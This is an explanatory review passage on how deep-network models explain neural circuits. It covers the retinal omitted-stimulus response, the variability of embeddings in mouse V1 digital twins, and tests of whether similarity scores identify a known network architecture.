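When a regular series of flashes stops, some retinal ganglion cells fire a burst at a fixed delay after the next flash was due. *Detection and prediction of periodic patterns by the retina* (Schwartz, Harris and colleagues, 2007) reported this *omitted-stimulus response* in salamanders and mice. Two groups have since proposed different circuits to explain its timing. One circuit came from a deep network that reproduces the response. The other came from experiments that blocked inhibition, and the results in mice contradict the first circuit.

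### The timing of the burst

Suppose an experimenter varies the period of the flashes and plots the delay from the last flash to the peak of the burst against the period. If the cell responds to the end of the series, the delay is the same for every period and the plot has a slope of 0. If the cell fires at a fixed delay after the missing flash, the slope is 1, because that flash was due one period after the last one. Slowing the flashes from 16 to 6 per second lengthens the period from 62.5 to 166.7 ms, so in the second case the burst would peak 104 ms later.

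Schwartz and Berry (2008), in *Sophisticated Temporal Pattern Recognition in Retinal Ganglion Cells*, found that the burst in individual salamander cells follows changes as small as 5 ms in the flash period. Using drugs, they found that the response requires ON bipolar cells but not inhibition from amacrine cells, which act on bipolar and ganglion cells. They suggested that ON bipolar cells resonate with the flashes, but later recordings from bipolar cells did not show the oscillations that one such model requires.

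The burst is easy to explain. Dark flashes suppress an ON cell, and if the cell's filter has two phases of opposite sign, its activity rebounds when the flashes stop. An LN model with such a filter therefore produces a burst, but the time of the burst's peak does not shift by the same amount as the flash period. In an earlier model with separate ON and OFF pathways, the start of the burst moved with the period but the peak did not.

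### Reducing a deep network to three channels

In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) looked for an explanation inside a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. An earlier study had fitted the network to salamander ganglion cells' responses to natural movies. Its first layer has eight filters, or *channels*, each applied at 36 by 36 positions, for 10,368 units in total. A second layer of filters and a final summation convert the first layer's outputs into a firing rate. The training movies contained no artificial flash sequences, yet the network produced the omitted-stimulus response and several other well-known retinal responses.

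To find out which units produce the burst, Tanaka and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients. It raises the stimulus contrast from zero to its full value in small steps and averages how strongly the output depends on each unit along the way. If $z_u$ is the filtered stimulus in unit $u$ at full contrast, the unit's contribution to the response $r$ is

$$A_u = z_u\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r}{\partial z_u}\bigg|_{\alpha\mathbf{x}}\,d\alpha$$

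where $\alpha\mathbf{x}$ is the stimulus at a fraction $\alpha$ of its full contrast. If a blank stimulus gives no response, the contributions add up exactly to $r$.

A unit's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. For example, if $r=z_1z_2$, with $z_1=3$ and $z_2=2$, the response is 6. The average dependence on $z_1$ is 1 and the average dependence on $z_2$ is 1.5, so each unit contributes 3, but silencing either one would reduce the response to 0.

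The flashes fill the whole screen, so all the units in a channel receive the same filtered input, and their contributions can be summed. This reduces 10,368 contributions to eight:

$$r = \sum_{c=1}^{8} G_c(\mathbf{x})\,z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the filtered stimulus in channel $c$, and $G_c$ is the channel's *effective weight*, which combines everything that happens between the first layer and the output.

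Tanaka and colleagues then kept only the channels with large contributions. An OFF channel accounted for most of the small responses to individual flashes, and two ON channels accounted for the burst. The first ON channel has a filter with an early peak and a long tail, so it adds up the effects of several recent flashes and contributes more when the flashes are close together. The second has a later peak and a short tail, so it responds only to the last flash and contributes the same amount at every flash rate. The burst therefore peaks earlier after fast flashes, when the first channel contributes more, and later after slow flashes, when the second dominates.

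Because earlier work had found that the first-layer channels resemble bipolar cells, Tanaka and colleagues proposed that the response arises from three bipolar pathways with different timing. Their reduced model reproduced a shift in the peak, which the earlier model with ON and OFF pathways had not. However, the reduced model's effective weights come from the full network and change with the stimulus, so they can hide later processing that the three-channel diagram leaves out.

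### Blocking inhibition in the mouse retina

In *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024) tested whether amacrine cells control the timing of the response. They showed mouse retinas sequences of 12 dark flashes, each lasting 40 ms, at rates between 6 and 16 per second. Of the 143 ON cells that responded after the flashes stopped, 40 had a burst whose timing shifted with the flash period with a slope of at least 0.7.

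They then added strychnine, which blocks glycine, the transmitter that some amacrine cells use. In 12 cells that had tracked the period, the burst remained, but the average slope fell from 1.13 to 0.07. Strychnine hardly changed the burst's timing after the fastest flashes, but made it come much earlier after slow ones. Glycinergic inhibition therefore seems to delay the burst after slow flashes.

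Other stimuli showed that the tracking depends on the pattern of flashes. A single dark step, matched to a flash series in either duration or average brightness, produced a response at nearly the same delay every time. When Ebert and colleagues kept the average brightness constant by brightening the gaps between flashes, the slope was 0.74, compared with 0.89 for the original flashes. When they kept it constant by making each flash last half a period, the slope fell to $-0.13$, so the retina does not predict the next flash in every regular sequence.

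### A synapse that weakens with use

Ebert and colleagues explain these results with a model in which a ganglion cell receives three inputs. Excitation and slightly slower inhibition, both from ON pathways, produce the rebound. A third input, from a glycinergic OFF amacrine cell, inhibits the ganglion cell during dark flashes and briefly afterwards. This lingering inhibition suppresses the early part of the rebound and delays its peak.

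The amacrine cell's synapse is *depressing*, which means that it weakens with use as it runs short of transmitter. If $n$ is the fraction of transmitter available and $V$ is the amacrine cell's voltage above threshold, then

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = k_{\text{rec}}(1-n)-\beta k_{\text{rel}}Vn$$

The first term describes recovery and the second describes release. Under a steady voltage, $n$ settles at $k_{\text{rec}}/(k_{\text{rec}}+\beta k_{\text{rel}}V)$. With the model's constants, this is 0.91 at 2.5 mV and 0.71 at 10 mV. The flash rate matters because the synapse recovers with a time constant of 100 ms. If release stopped between flashes, the synapse would regain 72% of its lost strength in the 127 ms gaps at 6 flashes per second, but only 20% in the 22.5 ms gaps at 16 per second.

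In the full simulation, depression reduces the inhibitory current by about 30% at the fastest rate and 10% at the slowest. Inhibition therefore delays the burst less after fast flashes, and the model's slope is slightly above 1. Keeping the synapse's strength constant lowers the slope to about 0.3, as does removing the glycinergic input to imitate strychnine. The slope measured with strychnine was lower, at 0.07, but its standard error was 0.18, so the gap could be due to chance.

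Ebert and colleagues chose the synapse's constants in their 19-parameter model by hand to produce the slope of 1, so that slope is not a prediction. A better test is what happens after only five flashes, when the synapse has not yet reached a steady level of depression. The model predicted that the slope would fall from about 1.15 to about 0.65. In recordings from one mouse it fell much less, from 0.84 to 0.69, and the differences in delay at individual flash rates were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Selection may also explain part of this fall if the researchers chose cells for their high slopes after 12 flashes, because chance alone would then tend to make the slopes lower in a second measurement. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the fall to 0.07 under strychnine.

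### Equal predictions until inhibition is blocked

A simplified calculation shows why the burst's timing in an intact retina cannot distinguish the two explanations. Let $a(t)$ be an early input to the ganglion cell and $b(t)$ a late one, and let $q$ rise from 0 after slow flashes to 1 after fast ones. Then

$$b(t)+q\,a(t) = \big[b(t)+a(t)\big]-(1-q)\,a(t)$$

The left side has two excitatory inputs, and the early one is stronger after fast flashes, as in Tanaka and colleagues' circuit. The right side has constant excitation, partly cancelled by inhibition that is weaker after fast flashes, as in Ebert and colleagues' circuit. The two sides are equal at every moment and every flash rate. Blocking inhibition removes the last term on the right but doesn't change the left side.

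Suppose $a$ and $b$ are bell curves of equal height that peak at 100 and 200 ms, each with a standard deviation of 60 ms. The table gives the time of the peak.

| Circuit | After fast flashes | After slow flashes |
|---|---|---|
| Either circuit, intact | 150 ms | 200 ms |
| Excitatory circuit, inhibition blocked | 150 ms | 200 ms |
| Inhibitory circuit, inhibition blocked | 150 ms | 150 ms |

The mouse cells behaved as in the last row. A circuit that gets its timing only from excitatory bipolar inputs cannot explain why the shift disappeared under strychnine.

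The first circuit may also have difficulty producing the full 104 ms shift. The sum of two single-peaked inputs can peak only between their individual peaks, so the inputs' peaks would have to be at least 104 ms apart. If the inputs are also narrow, the burst splits in two instead of shifting smoothly. Ebert and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether the deep network's burst shifts with the correct slope.

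### What the drug experiment rules out

The strychnine result contradicts the three-bipolar interpretation, but not necessarily the deep network. The network does not label any channels as amacrine cells or simulate the drug, so it makes no prediction about strychnine until someone decides which channels represent which cells. Ebert and colleagues suggest that the ON channels combine properties of bipolar and amacrine cells.

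Attribution alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. A filtered input of $-3$ with a weight of 1 and an input of 3 with a weight of $-1$ both contribute $-3$. The first could be a bipolar cell that reduces its excitation, and the second an amacrine cell that increases its inhibition. Even if the network matches the burst and the contributions add up exactly to its output, the reduced circuit can still differ from the one in the retina, because several circuits could have produced the same timing.

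The species also differ, since the network modeled salamander cells and the strychnine experiment used mice. Schwartz and Berry found that the salamander response does not require amacrine inhibition, which seems to conflict with the mouse result. But Ebert and colleagues point out that the earlier work tested whether the response was present, not whether its timing still followed the period. The mouse retina also still produced the burst under strychnine. Measuring the slope in salamander retina under strychnine would show whether the first explanation fails there too. Virgili and Marre present the case as a warning about deep networks but do not mention the species difference. Marre also co-wrote the mouse study.

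The explanation based on a depressing inhibitory synapse is also uncertain. Strychnine blocks glycine throughout the retina, and no available method removes a synapse's depression without also changing its strength. Ebert and colleagues found that a model with depression in the bipolar cells' synapses also shifts the burst. They reject it because it doesn't readily explain the strychnine result, and because changes in brightness and contrast were neither necessary nor sufficient for the shift. A drug that blocks GABA, the other main inhibitory transmitter, gave inconsistent results. According to a review of amacrine cells, *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, nobody has yet identified the specific cells involved.

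One could test the depressing synapse more directly by recording the inhibitory current in a ganglion cell and blocking glycine to isolate the glycinergic part. If the model is right, that part should weaken during a series of flashes, and weaken more at 16 flashes per second than at 6.

### Reduced circuits as hypotheses

Tanaka and colleagues present their reduced circuits as hypotheses for later experiments to test. On this view, the three-pathway circuit served its purpose, because it was specific enough for a drug experiment to contradict. It had only a few components, each with a defined effect on the timing. The full network, with its millions of parameters, did not provide a hypothesis that specific.

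They also applied the method to three other responses, and the resulting circuits agreed with earlier explanations. For example, ganglion cells fire sooner after a large drop in brightness than after a small one. In the reduced circuit, this effect comes from fast OFF excitation that a slow ON pathway cuts short, and drug experiments had already shown that the effect needs both ON and OFF bipolar cells. This agreement suggests that the method can find plausible mechanisms, but it is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction because the researchers already knew the earlier explanations. The omitted-stimulus circuit was the only new hypothesis among the four, and its explanation of the timing failed in the mouse.

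Tanaka and colleagues leave open whether networks with different starting values, architectures or recordings would reduce to the same circuits. Disagreement between networks would suggest that the data do not determine the circuit, but agreement would not show that the data do, just as agreement between restarts of a single model would not. They also propose searching for stimuli to which a complex model and a simpler one respond differently, much as DiMattina and Zhang chose stimuli to discriminate between models.

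### Adding the wiring diagram

Virgili and Marre propose limiting the possible explanations by building known anatomy into the models. If each component of a network corresponds to an identified cell type, and the connections match a connectome, the network has fewer free parameters and its parts have a definite biological meaning. They cite a model of the retina that used the reconstructed connections between bipolar cells and one type of ganglion cell to predict how the ganglion cell would respond to textures of different orientations. They also suggest inactivating particular cell types experimentally to establish which part of a model corresponds to which cell.

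A connectome could identify which amacrine cells contact the ganglion cells that show the omitted-stimulus response, and a model built on it would have to include those amacrine cells. A drug experiment would then correspond to a specific change in the model, such as setting the output of every glycinergic cell to zero. But the connectome alone would not determine which of the two explanations is correct, because the fitted model could still give the amacrine connections little weight and get the timing from the bipolar cells.

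Virgili and Marre acknowledge that a static map does not fully specify how synapses change with use. In Ebert and colleagues' model, the depressing synapse and the synapse of constant strength have the same wiring, but one gives a slope of about 1 and the other about 0.3. Choosing between them requires recordings of how the synapse responds to repeated stimulation.

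## Mouse visual cortex models that predict alike and differ inside

Tanaka and colleagues left open whether deep networks with different architectures or starting values would reduce to the same circuit. Mouse V1 allows a similar comparison because researchers have trained many networks on the same recordings. They call a network a *digital twin* when it predicts the recorded neurons' responses to new stimuli well enough to stand in for the animal in some experiments. Twins with nearly equal prediction scores can differ in their internal features, and a penalty on the last layer of weights can change what an analyst concludes about the neurons.

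### A shared core and a readout for each neuron

Fitting a separate deep network to every neuron would take far more images than an experimenter can show in one session. A twin therefore has a *core*, which computes features that all the neurons share, and a small *readout* for each neuron. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, write the predicted response of neuron $i$ as

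$$\hat r_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{z}_i^{\top}\boldsymbol{\phi}(\mathbf{x};\,p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the centre of the neuron's receptive field, $\boldsymbol\phi$ lists the core's features at that position, and $\mathbf{z}_i$ holds one weight per feature. If the core computes 128 features on a map of 36 by 64 positions, each neuron adds 128 weights and two coordinates to the fit. Giving every feature its own weight at every position would add 294,912 weights per neuron.

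Researchers call this design a *Gaussian readout* because during training the model draws the position from a bell curve that narrows as the fit improves. According to *V1T* (2023), the model can also use a neuron's location in the cortex to help find $p_i$, since V1 is laid out like a map of the visual field. The older *factorized readout* learns a mask, which contains a weight for every position, and multiplies it by the feature weights.

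Training adjusts the core and all the readouts together. The vector $\mathbf{z}_i$, called the neuron's *embedding*, then summarizes the neuron's function in a short list of numbers. Several groups have sorted neurons into functional cell types by clustering their embeddings. This makes sense only if the data determine how the embeddings are arranged.

### Why embeddings change between training runs

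For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$\mathbf{z}_i^{\top}\boldsymbol\phi = \big(M^{-\top}\mathbf{z}_i\big)^{\top}\big(M\boldsymbol\phi\big)$$

A core that computes the features $M\boldsymbol\phi$ therefore gives the same predictions as the original core if the readout vectors change to match. The energy model's filters can similarly change without altering its predictions, but only by rotation. A rotation would not harm a search for cell types, because it preserves the distances between embeddings, but other matrices can change which neurons are neighbours.

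Suppose a core computes two uncorrelated features $a$ and $b$, each with variance 1, and three neurons have the embeddings $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,1.8)$. The first neuron is closer to the third (distance 0.8) than to the second (distance 1). Another core computes $a$ and $0.6a+0.8b$, each also with variance 1. The equivalent embeddings are $(0.25,1.25)$, $(1.25,1.25)$ and $(-0.35,2.25)$, and the first neuron is now closer to the second. In *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024) fix the scale of each feature, but this example shows that doing so does not remove the ambiguity.

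Even within one core, two neurons with the same function can have quite different embeddings if some features are redundant. For example, if two features are identical, the readout vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ all give the same response.

Equivalent parameterizations are only part of the explanation. Turishcheva and colleagues trained each model from three random seeds, which set the starting values, and the runs learned somewhat different functions. Without a penalty on the Gaussian readout, the responses predicted in different runs had an average correlation of 0.76, so one run's predictions accounted for only about 58% of the variance in another's. The correlation rose to 0.85 after the researchers removed redundant features.

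### Eight encoders trained on the same mice

Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, varied the architecture while keeping the data and the training objective fixed. Their recordings came from V1 in three mice moving freely around an arena. In each twin, a visual encoder turns every video frame into 108 features. A recurrent stage with 512 units combines five successive frames, and a separate readout for each mouse predicts its neurons' next responses. Seven of the eight encoders were standard image-recognition architectures, and the eighth was a small convolutional network from Xu and colleagues (2023). Lima and colleagues trained each encoder three times with different seeds.

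After training, the researchers froze the twins and fitted *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of a twin's internal features. The orientation probe had to assign gratings to one of eight orientation ranges, and the test gratings differed from the training ones in contrast, noise and blur. The contrast probe had to detect a briefly flashed striped patch. The motion probe had to distinguish between two directions of motion in a cloud of dots. The table shows two pairs of encoders with similar prediction scores. Neural prediction is the correlation with held-out responses, averaged over neurons, and the contrast and motion scores are accuracies averaged over easy and hard stimuli.

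| Encoder | Neural prediction | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Xu encoder and SqueezeNet are almost indistinguishable except on orientation, where they differ by 16 percentage points. SqueezeNet's orientation score varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.091 compared with 0.022 for the Xu encoder. With only three seeds per model, a t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

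In a second case, RegNet did better on orientation and AlexNet on motion, both by more than three standard errors, so neither encoder is better at everything.

Two models with equal scores can also make different predictions. Suppose noise limits the correlation between a model's predictions and a neuron's recorded responses to 0.7. If two models both score 0.53, each model's predictions have a correlation of 0.76 with the neuron's true mean response, but the correlation between the two models' predictions could be as low as 0.15.

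Across all eight encoders, however, those that predicted neural activity better also tended to have better probe scores. The correlation was 0.88 for contrast ($p=0.004$), 0.79 for orientation ($p=0.02$) and 0.69 for motion ($p=0.06$, not significant). Prediction scores therefore seem to provide some information about a twin's internal features.

Eight architectures are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the orientation correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.96. The result also depends on ShuffleNet, the worst predictor, which scored poorly on every probe. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published averages fall to about 0.71 for contrast and 0.68 for orientation, and neither is significant. Lima and colleagues describe the relationships as trends within one family of models.

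The spread of the recurrent units' activity over different patterns showed a similar trend. If the variance of the $k$th principal component is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, the tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance when $\alpha=1$ and a hundredth when $\alpha=2$. In earlier recordings from mouse V1, $\alpha$ was close to 1. The twins generally had larger exponents, so a few patterns dominated their activity, but the twins that predicted better had exponents closer to V1's ($r=-0.81$).

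### What a probe can show

A linear probe measures what information can be decoded linearly from the twin's internal features. It does not show that the twin uses that information to predict neural responses, because the probe has its own weights and bypasses the twin's readouts. A feature could represent orientation perfectly and still have no effect on any predicted response.

The orientation probe can also score low when the information is present. Suppose vertical gratings give two features the values $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, depending on where the stripes fall, and horizontal gratings give $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. No weighted sum of the features separates the two orientations, but their product does. The probe uses the encoder's output, and the nonlinear recurrent stage that follows the encoder could compute something like this product. SqueezeNet's features may therefore contain as much information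 about orientation as the Xu encoder's, in a form that the probe cannot use.

One could test whether a twin uses the orientation information by removing the directions that the probe relies on from the encoder's output and measuring how much neural prediction worsens. DiMattina and Zhang's approach could help determine which twin is closer to the mouse, by showing the animal gratings for which the two twins predict different responses. Testing whether prediction scores can identify the right architecture is easier when the target is a known network.

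Limiting the number of features in the readout can also expose differences between models that can be missed in an average score. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that a regression on many model features can predict a neuron well even if no single feature resembles it. The paper therefore allowed only $k$ features per neuron. In V2, the visual area after V1, models differed mainly in how well their few best features predicted responses, and adding more features improved all of them at roughly the same rate.

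### Readout penalties and the consistency of cell groups

Turishcheva and colleagues studied how the readout penalty affects embeddings, using V1 responses to natural images from seven mice. They grouped the neurons separately for each seed and compared the groupings with the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how well two groupings agree about which pairs of neurons belong together. The index is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for chance agreement. If two runs each divide 100 neurons into two groups of 50 but disagree about 20 of the neurons, the index is 0.35.

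All the penalties were sparsity penalties on the sum of absolute readout weights, and the factorized readout also had a sparsity penalty on its mask. In the table, tuning error is the average difference between the estimates of a neuron's orientation tuning from two seeds, relative to how much the tuning varies across neurons.

| Readout and penalty | Prediction of recordings | Consistency of groups | Correlation between seeds' predictions | Tuning error |
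|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized | Lower | Higher than Gaussian without penalty | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian, no penalty | High | Low | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian, strong uniform penalty | Lower | No better than without penalty | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian, adaptive penalty | High | Highest | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The uniform penalty made the embeddings look more clustered in two-dimensional plots, but the neurons grouped together still differed from seed to seed. Redundant features may be one reason. If two features are identical, the weight vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ have the same sum of absolute weights, so the penalty does not favor any of them.

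The factorized readout works differently because doubling its mask and halving its feature weights leaves the prediction unchanged but alters the penalty. The effective strength of the penalty on the feature weights therefore differs from neuron to neuron. The adaptive penalty gives the Gaussian readout similar flexibility by adjusting its strength for each neuron. This adaptive penalty produced the most consistent groups without reducing accuracy, although Turishcheva and colleagues say the consistency was still not very high in absolute terms.

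They also tried deleting features after training, each time removing the feature that mattered least for prediction and retraining the rest. They could remove between a third and a half of the features without reducing accuracy. The deletions made the groups more consistent for Gaussian readouts with a uniform penalty, but not for those without one.

A strong uniform penalty also flattened each neuron's tuning curves by pulling its predicted responses towards their average. The model neurons appeared less selective for orientation, more tolerant of shifts in a grating's stripes, and less suppressed by large stimuli or by a second grating at right angles. An analyst using the twin with this penalty would find more cells that resemble complex cells, and weaker signs of normalization, than one using the unpenalized twin of the same mice.

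Which readout was most reproducible depended on the measure. The adaptive penalty gave the most consistent groups, but the factorized readout had the smallest disagreement between seeds on all four tuning properties tested. Strong uniform penalties made predictions more correlated between seeds but tuning estimates less consistent.

### A penalty that favours groups

Inconsistent groups could mean that V1 has discrete functional cell types and that unstable embeddings hide them. They could also mean that the neurons vary continuously, so that any division into groups is arbitrary. Nellen and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by adding a loss that rewards clustered embeddings. During training, the model calculates the probability $q_{ij}$ that neuron $i$ belongs to group $j$, and then a sharper target:

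$$p_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij}^{2}/f_j}{\sum_k q_{ik}^{2}/f_k}, \qquad f_j = \sum_i q_{ij}$$

For two groups of equal size, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become targets of 0.94 and 0.06. The loss measures the mismatch between probabilities and targets, so reducing it moves each neuron towards the group it already resembles most.

This loss has a useless minimum. If all the group centres coincide, every neuron is equally likely to belong to each group, the targets equal the probabilities, and the loss is zero. An earlier version of the method, which fixed the width of the groups, collapsed to this solution on 2,500 simulated neurons from two well-separated groups. Nellen and colleagues avoided the collapse by estimating each group's width as well as its centre.

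They then tested the method on ganglion cells from a marmoset retina, where discrete types are well established. The groups had an adjusted Rand index of 0.96 across seeds and closely matched the known types. Predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.81.

In 54,569 V1 neurons from seven mice, the new loss roughly doubled the consistency of the groups compared with clustering the embeddings after training. At moderate strengths, it did not reduce prediction accuracy. At higher strengths, the groups looked more distinct in plots, but prediction got worse and consistency stopped improving. Nellen and colleagues suggest that the strong penalty created the visible groups by erasing real differences between neurons. Distinct groups in the plots may therefore reflect the penalty rather than cell types.

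They tried between 5 and 60 groups, and consistency did not peak at any number. They would expect a peak at the true number if V1 had discrete types of excitatory neurons, so they conclude that these neurons probably form a functional continuum.

The retinal test gives this conclusion only limited support because it was much easier. It used 145 labelled cells of four types, and the labels came from clustering the cells' responses. Simulating a population with dozens of overlapping types and as much noise as the mouse recordings would show whether the method could detect a peak under realistic conditions, while simulating a continuum would show how much consistency the loss can produce when there are no groups.

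Some of the inconsistency also comes from the clustering algorithm. When Nellen and colleagues reran the standard clustering on the same embeddings from one trained twin, changing only the starting values, the groups became increasingly unstable as their number grew. A low index therefore does not always mean that the embeddings have changed. The researchers recommend combining functional data with cell shape and gene expression, which has distinguished more cell types in the retina than function alone.

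## Testing whether prediction scores identify a known network

Nobody can check which digital twin is closest to the mouse's circuit, because that circuit is unknown. Researchers can instead run a ground-truth test, using a trained network in place of the brain. They record the responses of some of its units, treat its architecture as unknown, and score several candidate networks on how well they match the responses. If the standard comparison works, the candidate with the same architecture as the trained network should score highest.

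### A microprocessor in place of a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports an earlier test of this kind on a computer chip. The chip, the MOS 6502, was used in early home computers and game consoles, and engineers know how every part of it works. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started three video games, then analysed the activity with standard methods from neuroscience.

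Disabling the transistors one at a time showed that the chip needed 1,560 of them for all three games, 1,565 for none, and 385 for only some. An analyst might conclude from the last group that certain transistors specialize in Donkey Kong, although they only carry out simple operations such as addition. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples shown was directly involved in setting it. Granger causality infers influence from whether one signal helps to predict another. It correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, but in one game it missed the influence in the opposite direction.

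Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure but did not explain how the chip processes information. They recommended testing such methods on systems whose workings are known. They did not examine whether a score can pick the right model from a list of candidates.

### Two scores and an index

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this with six image-recognition networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional. CORnet-S is recurrent, so activity passes through the same connections several times. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which uses an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of an image. MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between fully connected operations that combine information across image patches and ones that combine it across features.

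Han and colleagues used each network in turn as the target. For every target except MLP-Mixer, one candidate had the same architecture and training images but had started training from different random values. The matching candidate for MLP-Mixer was an exact copy. The researchers sampled 3,000 units from each target layer and recorded the units' noiseless responses to 3,200 images of synthetic objects.

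The first score uses ridge regression to predict the responses of the target units, $Y$, from the responses of one candidate layer, $X$. The matrix $X$ has a row for each image and a column for each unit. The prediction is $XB$, with a ridge penalty on the weights $B$.

A target unit's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual responses to images left out of the fit. The layer's score is the median over its units, and each candidate's score is that of its best-scoring layer.

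The second score, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares two populations without fitting any weights. After subtracting each unit's mean response, one computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high if pairs of images that evoke similar response patterns in one network also do so in the other. It reaches 1 when the two sets of responses differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.

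The two scores can differ for the same candidate. Suppose the target has two uncorrelated features $a$ and $b$ of equal variance, and a candidate has $a$ and $0.1b$. Regression can predict the target almost perfectly by giving the weak feature a large weight, but the CKA is only 0.71. CKA therefore depends on the relative strength of features, which has little effect on the regression score.

To measure how clearly a score favours the right candidate, Han and colleagues defined an *identifiability index*:

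$$\frac{R-\bar W}{R+\bar W}$$

Here $R$ is the right candidate's score and $\bar W$ is the average score of the wrong candidates. If the right candidate scores 0.70 and all five wrong ones score 0.60, the index is 0.08. Because the index averages the wrong candidates' scores, it can be higher when one of them outscores the right candidate. If the right candidate still scores 0.70, but one wrong candidate scores 0.72 and the other four score 0.50, the index rises to 0.13.

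### Which architecture wins

For most target layers, the correct architecture had the highest median regression score. For several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong architecture scored highest. In one case, ResNet18's responses matched CORnet-S best, so an analyst would have inferred recurrent connections that ResNet18 does not have.

This error may occur because the two architectures are similar. A block of a residual network such as ResNet18 adds a correction to its input, $h_{l+1}=h_l+f_l(h_l)$. A recurrent network can repeat the same kind of update, $h_{t+1}=h_t+f(h_t)$. The two compute the same function if every residual block uses the same weights, but ResNet18's blocks have different weights. The error matters because neuroscientists have drawn conclusions about recurrence from such scores. Han and colleagues cite one study that argued for recurrent processing in visual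 cortex partly because recurrent networks predicted visual cortex better, and another that argued that feedforward connections are important because purely feedforward networks matched it better.

Even where the right architecture scored highest, its lead over some of the others was not statistically significant in many layers. CKA scored the right architecture highest for every target tested, though some wrong candidates scored nearly as high. The margins grew when the comparison used all the units in a layer instead of 3,000. Brain experiments record a much smaller share of neurons. Han and colleagues estimate that a sample as sparse as typical single-neuron recordings would contain only 1 to 200 units per layer.

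### Natural images and the number of images

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, the collection used to train the networks, 3,000 images from the web, and 135 images of textures and noise. The identifiability index was lowest for the textures and noise, even in the early layers, which correspond to the early visual areas that experimenters often study with such images. The index was at least as high for the web images as for the ImageNet photographs, so the test images need not come from the training collection.

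Textures and noise may do worse partly because there are so few images. With 135 images, regression has little data to estimate its weights, and CKA is high even for unrelated networks. For two populations of 3,000 independent random features, the expected CKA is about 0.96 with 135 images and 0.50 with 3,000 images. The bias is smaller for real networks because their features are correlated, but it still raises the scores of wrong candidates and so lowers the index. Repeating the test with 135 photographs would show how much of the difference comes from the type of image.

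### Convolution or attention

A neuroscientist is unlikely to have a candidate with exactly the brain's architecture, but could more realistically ask whether the brain works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, excluding each target's own architecture from the candidates. The table gives the number of target layers on which the two classes' average scores did not differ significantly.

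| Target | Layers | No significant difference, CKA | No significant difference, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 24 | 7 | 1 |

The average scores differed on most layers, but the scores of individual networks overlapped on almost all layers. Suppose the averages differ by 1.2 standard deviations. With 12 networks in one class and 14 in the other, this difference would be significant at the study's threshold of 0.01. But if an analyst picked one network at random from each class, the network from the class with the lower average would score higher about 20% of the time. A comparison of two or three networks, which is common in practice, could therefore easily favour the wrong class.

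### AlexNet predicts the brain as well as it predicts AlexNet

Han and colleagues also scored 15 networks on recordings from macaque visual cortex. In three of the four areas tested, the standard deviation of the scores across networks was less than 0.025. The scores varied more in V1 because networks built to imitate known properties of V1 did clearly better.

AlexNet's regression scores on the brain were as high as its scores on another AlexNet, or slightly higher. The visual cortex is not an AlexNet, so a model with the wrong architecture can score as high as one with the right architecture but weights from a different training run. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an architecture is right. However, recorded neurons may be easier to predict than network units, in which case equal scores would not mean equal similarity.

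Han and colleagues offer an optimistic reading of their results, that both scores identify architectures reasonably well under ideal conditions, especially in deep layers. They also offer a pessimistic one, that success depends heavily on the target and the images, and that even a difference as basic as convolution versus attention has little effect on the scores. The pessimistic reading seems more relevant to neuroscience because the optimistic one relies mainly on tests in which the right architecture was among the candidates.

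They recommend using more natural images, recording from more neurons, and adding tests that do not rely on overall similarity. For example, an experimenter could check whether distant parts of an image interact in a unit's response. A fully connected layer allows such interactions, while a convolutional layer with small filters does not.

### An automated search for a simulated circuit

Lueckmann and colleagues used a target closer to biology, a simulated zebrafish circuit with 36 units in three stages. The early pretectum receives visual motion signals and drives the late pretectum, which drives command neurons for swimming. The researchers had a language model write and revise programs that predict the circuit's activity, rather than choosing from a fixed list of candidates. The search covered up to 500 programs and favoured those with the lowest prediction error.

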